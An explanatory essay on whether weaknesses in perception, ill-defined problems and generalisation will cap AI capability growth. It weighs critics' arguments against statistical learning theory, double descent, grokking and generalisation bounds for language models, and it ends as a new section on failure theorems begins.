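# Would limits in perception, fuzzy problems and generalisation cap the growth of AI capability?

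## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Most leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values set by fitting them to examples. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their abilities have grown fast, and people disagree about how far the growth can go. Some critics hold that it must level off. They argue that these systems do well close to their training examples and poorly elsewhere, and that larger systems of the same kind will share this weakness, which resembles what statisticians call overfitting.

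No single critic lays the argument out in full. Pieced together from several of them, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Current AI systems perceive shallowly, handle ill-defined problems badly and generalise poorly, which is to say that they cope badly with cases that were not in their training data.
2. These faults share a root. A model that fits a finite sample of examples is reliable only near that sample.
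3. Scaling, meaning the use of more parameters, data or computation to train or run a model, does not remove the root.
4. Important abilities depend on what is missing.

Therefore the capability of such systems will level off.

Premise 1 concerns whether a weakness exists, premises 2 and 3 whether it is permanent, and premise 4 whether it would hold back growth. A system could have a real weakness that next year's training method removes, or a permanent one that hardly matters because people or other software compensate for it. Strictly, the premises imply a limit on the abilities that depend on what the system lacks, and they imply a limit on capability in general only if little else can improve without those abilities.

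### How training works

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights make up most of a model's parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) explains how neural networks work and argues that they are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can.

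Training starts with parameters that produce useless output. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes the loss, a number that is larger the worse the output was. It then works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and makes that change. Each parameter w becomes w − η × (∂loss/∂w), where η is a small step size. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous number of examples.

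Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model on the sliding-tile puzzle in which the player puts the numbers 1 to 15 in order. He invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" lists the scrambled board and then the moves that solve it. He trained the model only to predict the next symbol, but a model that does this well enough on any scrambled board is, in effect, solving the puzzle.

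Large language models begin the same way, but with text from the internet and books instead of puzzle solutions. This first stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data, is called pretraining. A multimodal model takes images or other media as well as text. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that scored well. The score may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as a unit test (a short program that tests whether a piece of code works) or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof). A score from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

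Developers have invested so heavily in scaling largely because of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the most persistent critic of scaling, recalled in Fortune (2025) the 2020 OpenAI paper that started the enthusiasm. The paper reported that error followed a power law in each of these three quantities, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size cuts the error by the same fraction.

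### Near the sample and far from it

Suppose someone learns to drive in a town over a summer. The distribution she learns from is the range of situations she could meet there and how probable each one is. Dry streets and traffic lights are common, and ice is very rare. Generalisation is driving well on streets in the town where she never practised. If she has learned coincidences of her practice route, such as braking wherever she sees a blue van because one was always parked before the junction, she has overfitted, and she will drive worse on new streets than on familiar ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on the training data and error on new data from the same distribution. If she made mistakes at 2% of junctions on the practice route and at 10% elsewhere in town, the gap would be eight percentage points.

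In January she moves to a mountain village. Her cases now come from a different source from the one she learned from, a change called distribution shift. An icy hairpin bend is out of distribution for her because such cases were very rare or impossible in her training.

The driver example also shows why "overfitting" is a loose name for the critics' concern. Overfitting concerns performance on fresh cases from the same source, while the critics mostly worry about cases from a different one. A driver with no generalisation gap in her home town can still slide off the mountain road. The two problems need separate evidence because learning theory offers guarantees for an unchanged source but, without further assumptions, none for a changed one.

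AlphaStar, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is a clear example of the second problem. It beat top human players, but Sublime points out that it could at first play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players adapt easily to a new map. AlphaStar also illustrates low sample efficiency, which means that a learner needs many examples to reach a given level of skill. DeepMind put AlphaStar's training at the equivalent of 200 years of human play. For AlphaGo Zero, the company's program for the board game Go, Sublime's estimate comes to about 44,750 years. Critics often attribute low sample efficiency to the second problem too, arguing that a learner reliable only near its examples needs examples of nearly every situation.

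### Depth of perception and fuzzy problems

"Depth of perception" is a working label, not a standard term, for how much of the structure in an input a system extracts and keeps available while it reasons. For example, two people glance into a kitchen. One notices a stove, a pan and a child. The other also notices that the pan's handle sticks out over the edge at the height of the child's hand, and still remembers this a minute later when somebody asks whether they can all go into the garden. The second person perceived the scene more deeply.

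François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, gives a machine example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, where an image classifier labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. The classifier detects the fur pattern but misses the shape of the furniture. Chollet uses the example to illustrate poor generalisation, but it illustrates shallow perception equally well, which is some reason to take seriously the idea that the two problems share a cause. Sublime instead places the problem in the network's first layers, which determine the format of the input a system can take and which features reach the rest of the system. A developer who changes those layers has to train the system again.

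A fuzzy problem is one whose goal or standard of success cannot be stated exactly enough for an automatic check. A program can check the product of two large numbers, but it's hard to specify what makes a good wedding speech, even though most guests can tell a good one from a bad one. Fuzzy problems are difficult to train on because gradient descent needs a loss function and reinforcement learning needs a score. Sublime raises the question of how to write such a function for a conversation, or even for a move in a game, when the best answer is unknown.

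Marcus now relies heavily on this point. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls this "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argues that it depended on Alpöge's guidance, the proof checker Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, and that biology, business and robotics have little comparable to Lean or the library. He therefore disputes how far the achievement carries over to problems without a checker.

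### How its holders put the argument

In *Breaking news*, a post on the limits of scaling, Marcus states premises 2 and 3. He says neural networks have trouble generalising beyond "the multidimensional space that surrounds their training examples". He grants that they are not just look-up tables and do generalise inside that space, but says there will always be outliers, so there will never be enough data. He dates his version of the argument to a 1998 paper on early neural networks.

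Marcus has cited as evidence a 2025 Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs are moved between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. He reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that a Claude model got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight, and that giving it the solution procedure did not help. He concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but answers that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a fair aim, but the human failures still make the result weaker evidence for premise 1, because a mistake in carrying out a long, tedious procedure need not come from an inability to generalise.

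Chollet describes deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". Such a curve can return points near or between the ones it was fitted to, and it doesn't change after training. In one of his examples, ChatGPT said for some months after its release that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weighed the same, because the familiar trick question compares one kilo of each. He thinks such faults are inherent to curve fitting. By his figures, language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but models that only retrieved what they had learned went from 0% to about 10% on ARC-AGI, his test made of small visual puzzles that are new to the test taker.

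Chollet's record on particular predictions is mixed. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras blog, he held that no amount of data would let a deep learning model read a product description and produce the matching code. Models now routinely write software from descriptions, and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls Claude Code impressive, though still prone to mistakes. This suggests that a general argument about curve fitting is a poor guide to which tasks will stay out of reach. It does not refute Chollet's diagnosis, since today's coding systems differ from the networks of 2017 in more than size.

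The essay *Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence*, posted on an internet forum, gives a shorter and more philosophical version of the argument. It says that overfitting and its opposite, underfitting (when a model is too crude to handle even its training examples), remain problems for any AI, and ones "that humans suffer from just as well". It adds that an AI without a teacher would have to check its own predictions and, like a person, would be unaware of its implicit assumptions. The comparison with humans changes what the argument can prove.

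### Four strengths of the claim

A ceiling is a level of capability that a kind of system cannot pass, however much anyone invests in it. Not all of the critics predict a ceiling, and those who do apply it to different kinds of system.

The forum essay makes the broadest claim, that any reasoner, biological or artificial, is limited. It argues that induction from past cases is never certain, rare events provide little data, chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead, and people change their behaviour in response to forecasts about them. These points are plausible, but they help very little in estimating where capability would level off. If the limits apply to humans too, they give no reason to expect AI to stop below or near the human level. The essay mostly raises doubts about whether intelligence far beyond that of many people working with computers is possible or worth its cost.

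Sublime makes the most explicit argument that progress must stop. Its argument is about neural networks in general, but it predicts that they will dominate AI for decades, so the limit would in practice apply to AI. The paper defines a quantity L for how far a trained system's competence reaches beyond its examples. L is positive if the system handles cases it never saw, zero if it handles only the examples, and negative if it fails even on those. Sublime holds that for a fixed architecture (the layout of the network) and a fixed problem, L approaches zero as the number of examples grows. It concludes that when each round of training builds on what the previous round mastered, as when a program plays against itself, the rounds add less and less until improvement stops.

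The conclusion does not follow. Sublime assumes the limiting behaviour of L without deriving it, and even if the assumption holds, gains that shrink towards zero can add up to an unlimited total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., for example, eventually passes any number you name. A ceiling requires the gains to shrink fast enough, and the argument does not specify how fast they shrink. It also assumes a fixed architecture. Sublime responds to the suggestion that developers might change the architecture by saying that a new network has to start training from scratch. That slows development but is hardly a barrier, since by the paper's own account AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and surpassed every earlier Go program in 40 days.

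Marcus and Chollet make a weaker claim, that today's training methods have a limit. Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and explicit, rule-based software handles planning and reasoning. He has said that neither neural networks nor deep learning is dead, and in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) he allows that AGI could bring the revolution that LLMs, in his view, probably never will. Chollet wants systems to search for a solution, or adjust themselves, while they work on a problem, and above all to assemble new programs on the spot.

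A limit on today's recipe for building AI need not cap later systems, because the recipe changes. Chollet himself says that everything changed in 2024, when models began to search and reason at length during a test. Results have since moved past his chapter, which describes ARC-AGI-2, the second version of his test, as far from solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on the third version, which places it in unfamiliar interactive environments. That score used the organisation's standard setup, meaning the software, tools and instructions around the model. With a setup adapted to the provider's models, the score was 99%, so the setup can matter as much as the model. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the result "extraordinarily vindicating", because the model writes out compact symbolic descriptions of each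 environment as it goes. He still expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks. If he is right about the symbols, the old recipe lacked something that developers have since added, so his diagnosis could be entirely correct and capability would still have kept growing.

The weakest version of the claim is only that progress will slow down. Marcus often argues for this too, sometimes alongside the stronger claim. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he traced the talk of diminishing returns from LLMs to an essay he wrote in 2022, and said that large training runs were not giving companies the results they expected. *Breaking news* discusses a study of multimodal models which found that each equal step of improvement on new tasks required exponentially more data. That could make further progress too expensive to pursue, but it isn't a ceiling, because performance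 keeps improving as long as somebody supplies the next multiple of data. How fast it improves each year depends on how quickly data, money and better methods arrive.

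## Overfitting and what statistical learning theory promises

Premise 2 is that current AI systems have faults because they fit a finite sample of examples. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that has studied, for decades, when good performance on a sample carries over to new cases. For a long time its practical lesson was to keep models small. Developers of neural networks built larger ones and got better results, and trying to explain why has changed what mathematicians can prove about large models.

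### Fitting a curve to noisy points

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) begin *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* with a textbook example. The true relationship between two quantities is a cubic, a curve whose formula contains powers of x up to x³. A student who doesn't know this has 20 measurements, each with a small random error, and wants a curve that will predict new ones.

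If she fits a straight line, it misses the bends and is wrong about old and new points alike, which is underfitting. A cubic comes close to all the points and predicts well. A polynomial of degree 19 has 20 adjustable coefficients, just enough to pass exactly through every point. It overfits, because matching the random error in every point makes it swing wildly between them and predict new points badly. Its training error is zero, so the generalisation gap makes up all of its error on new points.

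The straight line would have been wrong in much the same way whichever 20 points the student had measured. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. The degree-19 curve would look completely different after another 20 measurements, because it fits the chance variation in each set. This is called variance. More flexibility reduces bias and increases variance. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, describe what generations of students learned from this. As a model becomes more flexible, its error on new cases falls and then rises, tracing a U with a "sweet spot" at the bottom. They quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error, on the far side of the U, "will typically generalize poorly".

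### A bound on the gap

Learning theory turns this worry into a formula. Suppose that training picks one model from a finite set, and that the loss on any single case lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every model in the set satisfies

gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / 2n )

where

- the gap is the expected loss on a fresh case minus the average loss on the training examples;
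- H is the set of models (or "hypotheses") that training could have picked, and |H| is how many there are;
- n is the number of training examples, each drawn independently from the same distribution as the fresh case;
- d is the risk we accept that the guarantee fails, for example 0.01;
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. For a single model fixed before anyone looks at the data, the average loss on n independent examples is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. By the inequality, the chance that this estimate is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks the model after looking at the data, and one of many candidates may have a low average loss by luck. The chance that the estimate is too low by more than ε for at least one of the |H| candidates is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound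 equal to d and solving for ε gives the formula.

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ possible files of that size, so ln|H| is that exponent times 0.693, or about 1.1 × 10¹³. With 10¹² training examples, the bound is about 2.4. (The term for d adds less than 5 to a numerator of eleven trillion.) Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because the loss can't exceed 1. If somebody can compress the model to 10¹⁰ bits, a little over a gigabyte, the bound falls to about 0.06. A compressed model with a training loss of 0.30 would then almost certainly have an expected loss of no more than 0.36 on fresh cases.

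The bound drops below 1 only when the model takes up fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. The number of parameters affects the bound only through the size of the model's file.

But the compression scheme has to be fixed before training. Otherwise one could invent a scheme afterwards that encodes the finished model as the single bit "1". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a version of the bound that makes the advance choice explicit. Before training, the analyst gives each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. The bound holds for any such weights, though badly chosen ones make it looser. A natural choice halves the weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces the model. That length, the Kolmogorov complexity, can't be computed in general, but the size of any actual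 compressed file of the model is an upper limit on it, give or take a small correction. To compute a guarantee for a finished network, one can therefore measure its training loss, compress the network, and put the file size into the formula.

### Networks that can memorise anything

For years hardly anyone expected such bounds to work for neural networks, and one experiment illustrated the difficulty. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then trained the same networks on a copy in which every label had been replaced with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Because random labels contain no pattern to learn, a network can fit them only by memorising.

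The networks fitted them almost perfectly, using the same training settings and only modestly more time. The table gives results without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Training accuracy was above 99.8% in every case, and random guessing would score 10% on the test.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
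|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 10.48% |

The classical measures of a model's flexibility cannot explain these numbers. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of models can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the set can fit random labels. Networks that can fit any labels score too high on both measures to give a useful bound on test error. The measures also describe the set of possible networks, which is the same for true and random labels, so they can't explain why accuracy is 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones. The number of parameters doesn't explain the results either, since the plain network has the most parameters and the worst result on true labels.

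Deliberate measures against overfitting also don't account for much of the success. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures together raised Inception's accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, accuracy on new pictures declined steadily as the share of false labels grew. The networks memorised the false labels while learning from the true ones.

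The experiment partly supports the critics. It shows that these networks can get a perfect score on their training examples without learning anything general, so a good score on those examples is no evidence of understanding. But it also weakens the critics' case, because the same networks do far more than memorise when they are trained on real data.

### Past the point of perfect fit

If the student goes on from degree 19 to degree 1,000, infinitely many curves of that degree pass through all 20 points, and the fitting procedure determines which one she gets. When Nakkiran and colleagues tried this with gradient descent, the curve passed through every point and still stayed close to the true cubic.

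A reader commented that the result depended on how the team had scaled the polynomial's building blocks, which made the fitting procedure favour low powers over high ones. When the reader rescaled the blocks to equal size, the high-degree curve badly overfitted the data. The team tried the rescaling, agreed, and described the new curve as relatively smooth with narrow spikes, which was still much better than the curve with just enough parameters to hit every point. In this example, extra parameters were harmless only when the fitting procedure preferred simple curves.

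Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern on real data and named it double descent. They trained a simple type of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept adding adjustable features. Error on new digits fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training image and had no predictive ability. Error then fell again, to below its earlier minimum. At the peak, only one set of coefficients fits the training data perfectly, and the result is far from smooth. With more features, many perfect fits exist, and the training procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be the smoothest. In a small demonstration with 10 data points, the overall size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

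*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the blog post, extended this to deep networks in practical use, including transformers, the networks behind language models. Test error could fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, so longer training sometimes reversed overfitting. More data could also make results worse. A translation model of a certain size did worse with 4.5 times as many sentences because it was only just large enough to fit the larger set perfectly, which is where test error peaks. The peaks were highest when the team had deliberately mislabelled some training examples.

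OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, says the effect appears when developers use neither regularisation (any technique, such as weight decay, that favours simpler solutions) nor early stopping (ending training once error on held-out data stops falling). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that it generally does not show up in scaling studies of language models. Double descent therefore matters mainly because it refutes the rule that bigger models must overfit more. More recently, *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) analyses it using the theory of data compression, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies it in diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators.

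### When memorised noise is harmless

It remains odd that a model can fit false data and still predict well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out exactly when this is possible in the simplest setting, linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. With more inputs than examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and they studied the set whose weights are smallest overall.

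Their answer is that the noise needs somewhere to hide. Some directions in the space of inputs vary a lot from case to case and matter for predictions. Others hardly vary. If there are very many of the latter, the fitting procedure can spread the random errors thinly over them, and a new case will barely pick them up. The damage done by noise is, up to a constant, the noise variance times

k/n + n/R

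where n is the number of examples, k is the number of important directions, and R is the effective number of unimportant ones. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the unimportant directions, R equals (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...), which is simply their number when all the variances are equal. With 100 examples, one important direction and 10,000 equal unimportant ones, the damage is about 0.01 + 0.01, or 2% of the noise variance. With only 200 unimportant directions the n/R part alone would be 50%. Here too, having far more parameters than examples is a condition for success.

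Bartlett and colleagues' theorem is about linear regression, a very simple kind of model. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that even there, benign overfitting generally does not occur when the true relationship lacks the linear form the model assumes. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* (2025) reports that far less is known beyond linear regression. The theorem therefore does not show that whatever a large network memorises is harmless.

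### Learning the rule long after learning the answers

The strangest of these findings comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at OpenAI trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, on tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. For example, 12 divided by 5 is 80, because 5 × 80 = 400, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 97. The team gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 12 comes after 11. They trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

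The network got nearly all of the training half of the data right within 1,000 steps, but it was still guessing on the unseen half. By every classical standard it had overfitted, and there was no reason to continue. The team kept training it anyway. Accuracy on the unseen half improved very little until around 100,000 steps, then climbed until it was close to perfect near the millionth step. Weight decay cut the amount of data needed by more than half compared with most other changes the team tried.

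Grokking, as they called it, isn't inevitable. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, also modulo 97, the network never learned the rule within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95% of the table. Later work made grokking look less unusual. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced it to a mismatch between the weight settings that give a low training loss and those that give a low test loss, and showed that it could be produced on images and language and removed from the arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reported it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks.

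For premise 2, grokking is a clear case of a model going from memorising its training examples to learning a rule while the training data stays the same. But the test examples it got right were held out at random from the same operation table as the training examples, so this is still generalisation within one distribution.

### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson argues that a single, old explanation covers all of this except grokking, which he leaves aside. A model can safely be flexible enough to fit anything if it is biased towards the simplest of the solutions that fit. He calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on what the model can represent.

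His example, again from curve fitting, is a polynomial of degree 150 whose loss includes a penalty of γʲ × wⱼ² for each term, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on a coefficient of x of the same size. The fit is a straight line when the data lie on one, uses higher powers when the data are complicated, and matches the noise when the data are pure noise. This simple model behaves like the networks in Zhang's experiment.

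The compression bound fits this account because it depends on the compressed size of the model that training found, not on the other models it might have found. Random labels in ten categories contain about 3.3 bits of information each. A network that has memorised them has to store that much per picture even after compression, which is above the break-even point of 2.9, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. For true labels, the compressed network can be much smaller. Wilson cites a 2022 result that put the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

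Large networks are biased towards simple solutions even when nobody has written in a penalty for complexity, partly, it seems, because simple solutions occupy more of the parameter space. Many are "flat", meaning that the parameters can change a fair amount without spoiling the fit, and their share of all the solutions that fit grows as parameters are added. Wilson points to an experiment in which researchers drew parameter settings at random and stopped at the first one with a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones, so the bias can't come mainly from gradient descent. He accepts that nobody has fully explained why the bias strengthens with size. Whether simplicity is the right bias at all is also in question, because the "no free lunch" theorems rule out a bias that suits every conceivable problem.

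### Why language models needed new mathematics

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The formula requires n to be the number of independent examples, so n can't be the total number of tokens, because tokens in the same text depend on each other. After "the Eiffel Tower is in", for example, the next token is close to determined. A thousand consecutive tokens from one article therefore carry much less independent information than a thousand tokens each taken from a different article.

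Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with this by counting whole documents as examples. They also had to bound the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token and normally has no upper limit. They did this by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, so that no token ever gets a probability near zero. This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including one with more than 800 million parameters.

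A large model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the break-even point is about a hundredth of a bit per parameter. To get near such figures, the team trained models in which a much smaller set of numbers determines all the weights. These compressed models produced ungrammatical text. The result proved that a language model can do more than repeat its training data, but it did not apply to any model that people wanted to use.

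Seven months later Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a legitimate way to count tokens as data points. At each position, they compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its average loss if that token were redrawn from the true distribution, given the same preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever came before. The running total of these differences is a martingale, like winnings in a fair game where a player can choose each stake based on past rounds but can't expect to gain. Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can stray from zero, much as Hoeffding's does for independent examples. The resulting bound has almost the same form as before, but n is now the number of tokens.

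This made guarantees possible for real models. For Meta's LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 2 bits each, the expected loss was at most 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. Its first guess at the next token was wrong at most 47.5% of the time. To check that the guarantee covered more than word frequencies, the team also computed it for simple statistical models that look back only a token or two. The best of these had a guarantee of 10.5 bits on another dataset, compared with 7.6 for the language model GPT-2.

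The bounds were worse for bigger models, though. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 they were 6.39 bits and 58%. The bounds for every model used the same 1.2 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, two bits for each of 7 billion parameters added about 6 percentage points to the error bound, and two bits for each of 70 billion added about 20. Because a bound is only an upper limit, a looser one does not mean that the larger model overfitted more, and its training loss was lower. But the result does show that no one had yet proved that larger models of this kind generalise better.

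### Guarantees that improve with scale

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lets the data grow with the model, as developers do. For a fixed budget of computation, the best allocation is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio alone tightens the bound. Suppose the trillion-parameter model is trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens instead of 10¹², then compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which is about as far as standard methods go without much harm to performance. For a loss between 0 and 1, the simple formula then gives a bound of 0.26.

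Finzi and colleagues do better with a sharper inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies from token to token. Their bound depends on a complexity C, which is essentially the number of bits in the compressed model per training token, times 0.693. The limit on the gap is the sum of four terms:

- C × ln V, where V is the number of different tokens, so that ln V is the loss from random guessing;
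- Σ × √C, where Σ measures the variation of the loss;
- √(2C), the cost of mixing in some uniform guessing;
- the extra loss caused by compressing the model.

In the worked example, V is 50,000, each parameter takes 3 bits and C is about 1/9. The terms are roughly 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats, and the training loss is around 2. The guarantee is therefore far from vacuous, but it is very loose, because it allows the loss on fresh tokens to be nearly double the training loss, whereas the gap people observe in practice is tiny.

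The "provably" in the title is conditional. The theorem is that the gap shrinks with scale if the loss keeps following the scaling law fitted to it so far. The team evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The variation of the loss and the loss added by compression both fell as the models grew. But the two largest terms depend only on C, the number of bits per token, which doesn't change with scale if the number of bits per parameter is fixed. To show that C falls too, the team used the area under a model's loss curve to estimate how much information it takes from its data during training. In the Pythia models this information grew only as about the square root of the number of parameters, while the data grew in direct proportion to it. C must then fall, and the gap must shrink with it. At Pythia's scale this estimate gives a looser bound than file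 size does, but it should give a tighter one beyond somewhere around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Two 2026 papers continue the work on dependent data. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* derives a bound for text in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It uses a loss that stops falling once the most likely token leads the second most likely by a set margin, which reduces the number of examples needed. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* analyses transformers specifically.

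Overfitting in the classical sense is a minor problem in pretraining for a simpler reason too. Developers typically train the model on most of its data only once or a few times. On the first pass every example is new to the model, so the training loss is close to the loss on fresh data. This is less true of later stages of training, which may reuse a small set of examples many times, and the bounds for pretraining don't cover those stages.

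### Where this leaves premise 2

If premise 2 means that a larger model fitted to a finite sample must overfit more, it is wrong. Experiments had refuted it by 2019, and theorems now support the opposite conclusion at the scale at which people train language models.

The premise still holds in another form, because every guarantee in this section covers only test cases from the training distribution. The proofs need this condition because they use the training loss to estimate the average loss over the source of the training cases. If the test cases come from a different source, the training loss estimates the wrong quantity, and neither more data from the old source nor better compression fixes that. The token-level bounds cover even less. Lotfi and colleagues point out that theirs applies to new continuations of text that occurred in the training data, but not to new text. They also found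 that an estimate of the bounded quantity correlated closely with how well GPT-2 models of different sizes did on other tasks, but this result covers only a few models and is not part of the theorem.

Even when test cases come from the training distribution, the guarantees concern average error. If one driving situation in a thousand involves ice, a model that gets every icy case wrong and everything else right has an error of 0.1%, which is consistent with a very low error bound. Marcus's worry about outliers is therefore compatible with learning theory's proven results on large networks.

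However, the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a network will fail, and what counts as "near the sample" depends on how distance is measured. Wilson gives the example of a network that estimates which way a face is turned. Two photographs of faces at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network that has learned to represent faces by their angle places them close together. It can correctly estimate the angle of a face turned by 60 degrees after training only on quite different angles. The photograph is far from the training examples when measured in pixels, but the network has learned which differences matter. Experiments are needed to find out how often networks manage this on cases that really differ from their training data, because the theorems don't cover them.

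## Theorems that say a learning system must fail

Some researchers have looked for theorems proving that a learning system must go wrong somewhere, the opposite of learning theory's guarantees. If such a theorem also established the level at which capability stops growing, premise 3 (that scaling does not remove the root cause of the faults) would hold whatever the experiments found.

A useful question about each proof, as with the forum essay's limits on any reasoner, is whether it also applies to people. A proof that does might still limit AI somewhere above the human level, but it would have to show where that limit is.

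### Every labelling of three points

The best-known result is the no free lunch theorem. Suppose a visitor wants to predict from the temperature whether an outdoor pool will be open, and the temperature can only be 10, 20 or 30 degrees. The pool is either open or closed at each temperature, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules. She has seen whether it is open at 10 and 30 degrees and has to guess for 20.

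| Seen at 10° and 30° | Rules that fit (10°, 20°, 30°) | Rules for which her guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| closed, closed | 000, 010 | 1 of 2 |
| closed, open | 001, 011 | 1 of 2 |
| open, closed | 100, 110 | 1 of 2 |
| open, open | 101, 111 | 1 of 2 |

Every row contains one rule with the pool open at 20 degrees and one with it closed. Over all eight rules she scores 50%, and so does any other method, including tossing a coin. The general theorem extends this to any number of cases. If every possible rule is equally likely, the cases a learner has seen carry no information about the others.

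Real pools open when it is warm enough, so the rule can switch from closed to open as the temperature rises, but not back. That leaves 000, 001, 011 and 111. A visitor who assumes this knows the answer for 20 degrees unless the pool was closed at 10 and open at 30, in which case she has to guess. Averaged over the four rules, she scores 75%. Her assumption is an inductive bias, and it helps because real pools work the way she assumed.

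Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole picture. Researchers believe these networks train easily on photographs because this bias suits photographs. He adds that whether learning from examples works depends on our particular universe, so anyone who argues that it must fail needs evidence about that universe. The theorem alone doesn't provide that evidence, and it applies to people as much as to machines because its result doesn't depend on how the learner makes a guess.

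### Questions that every model gets wrong

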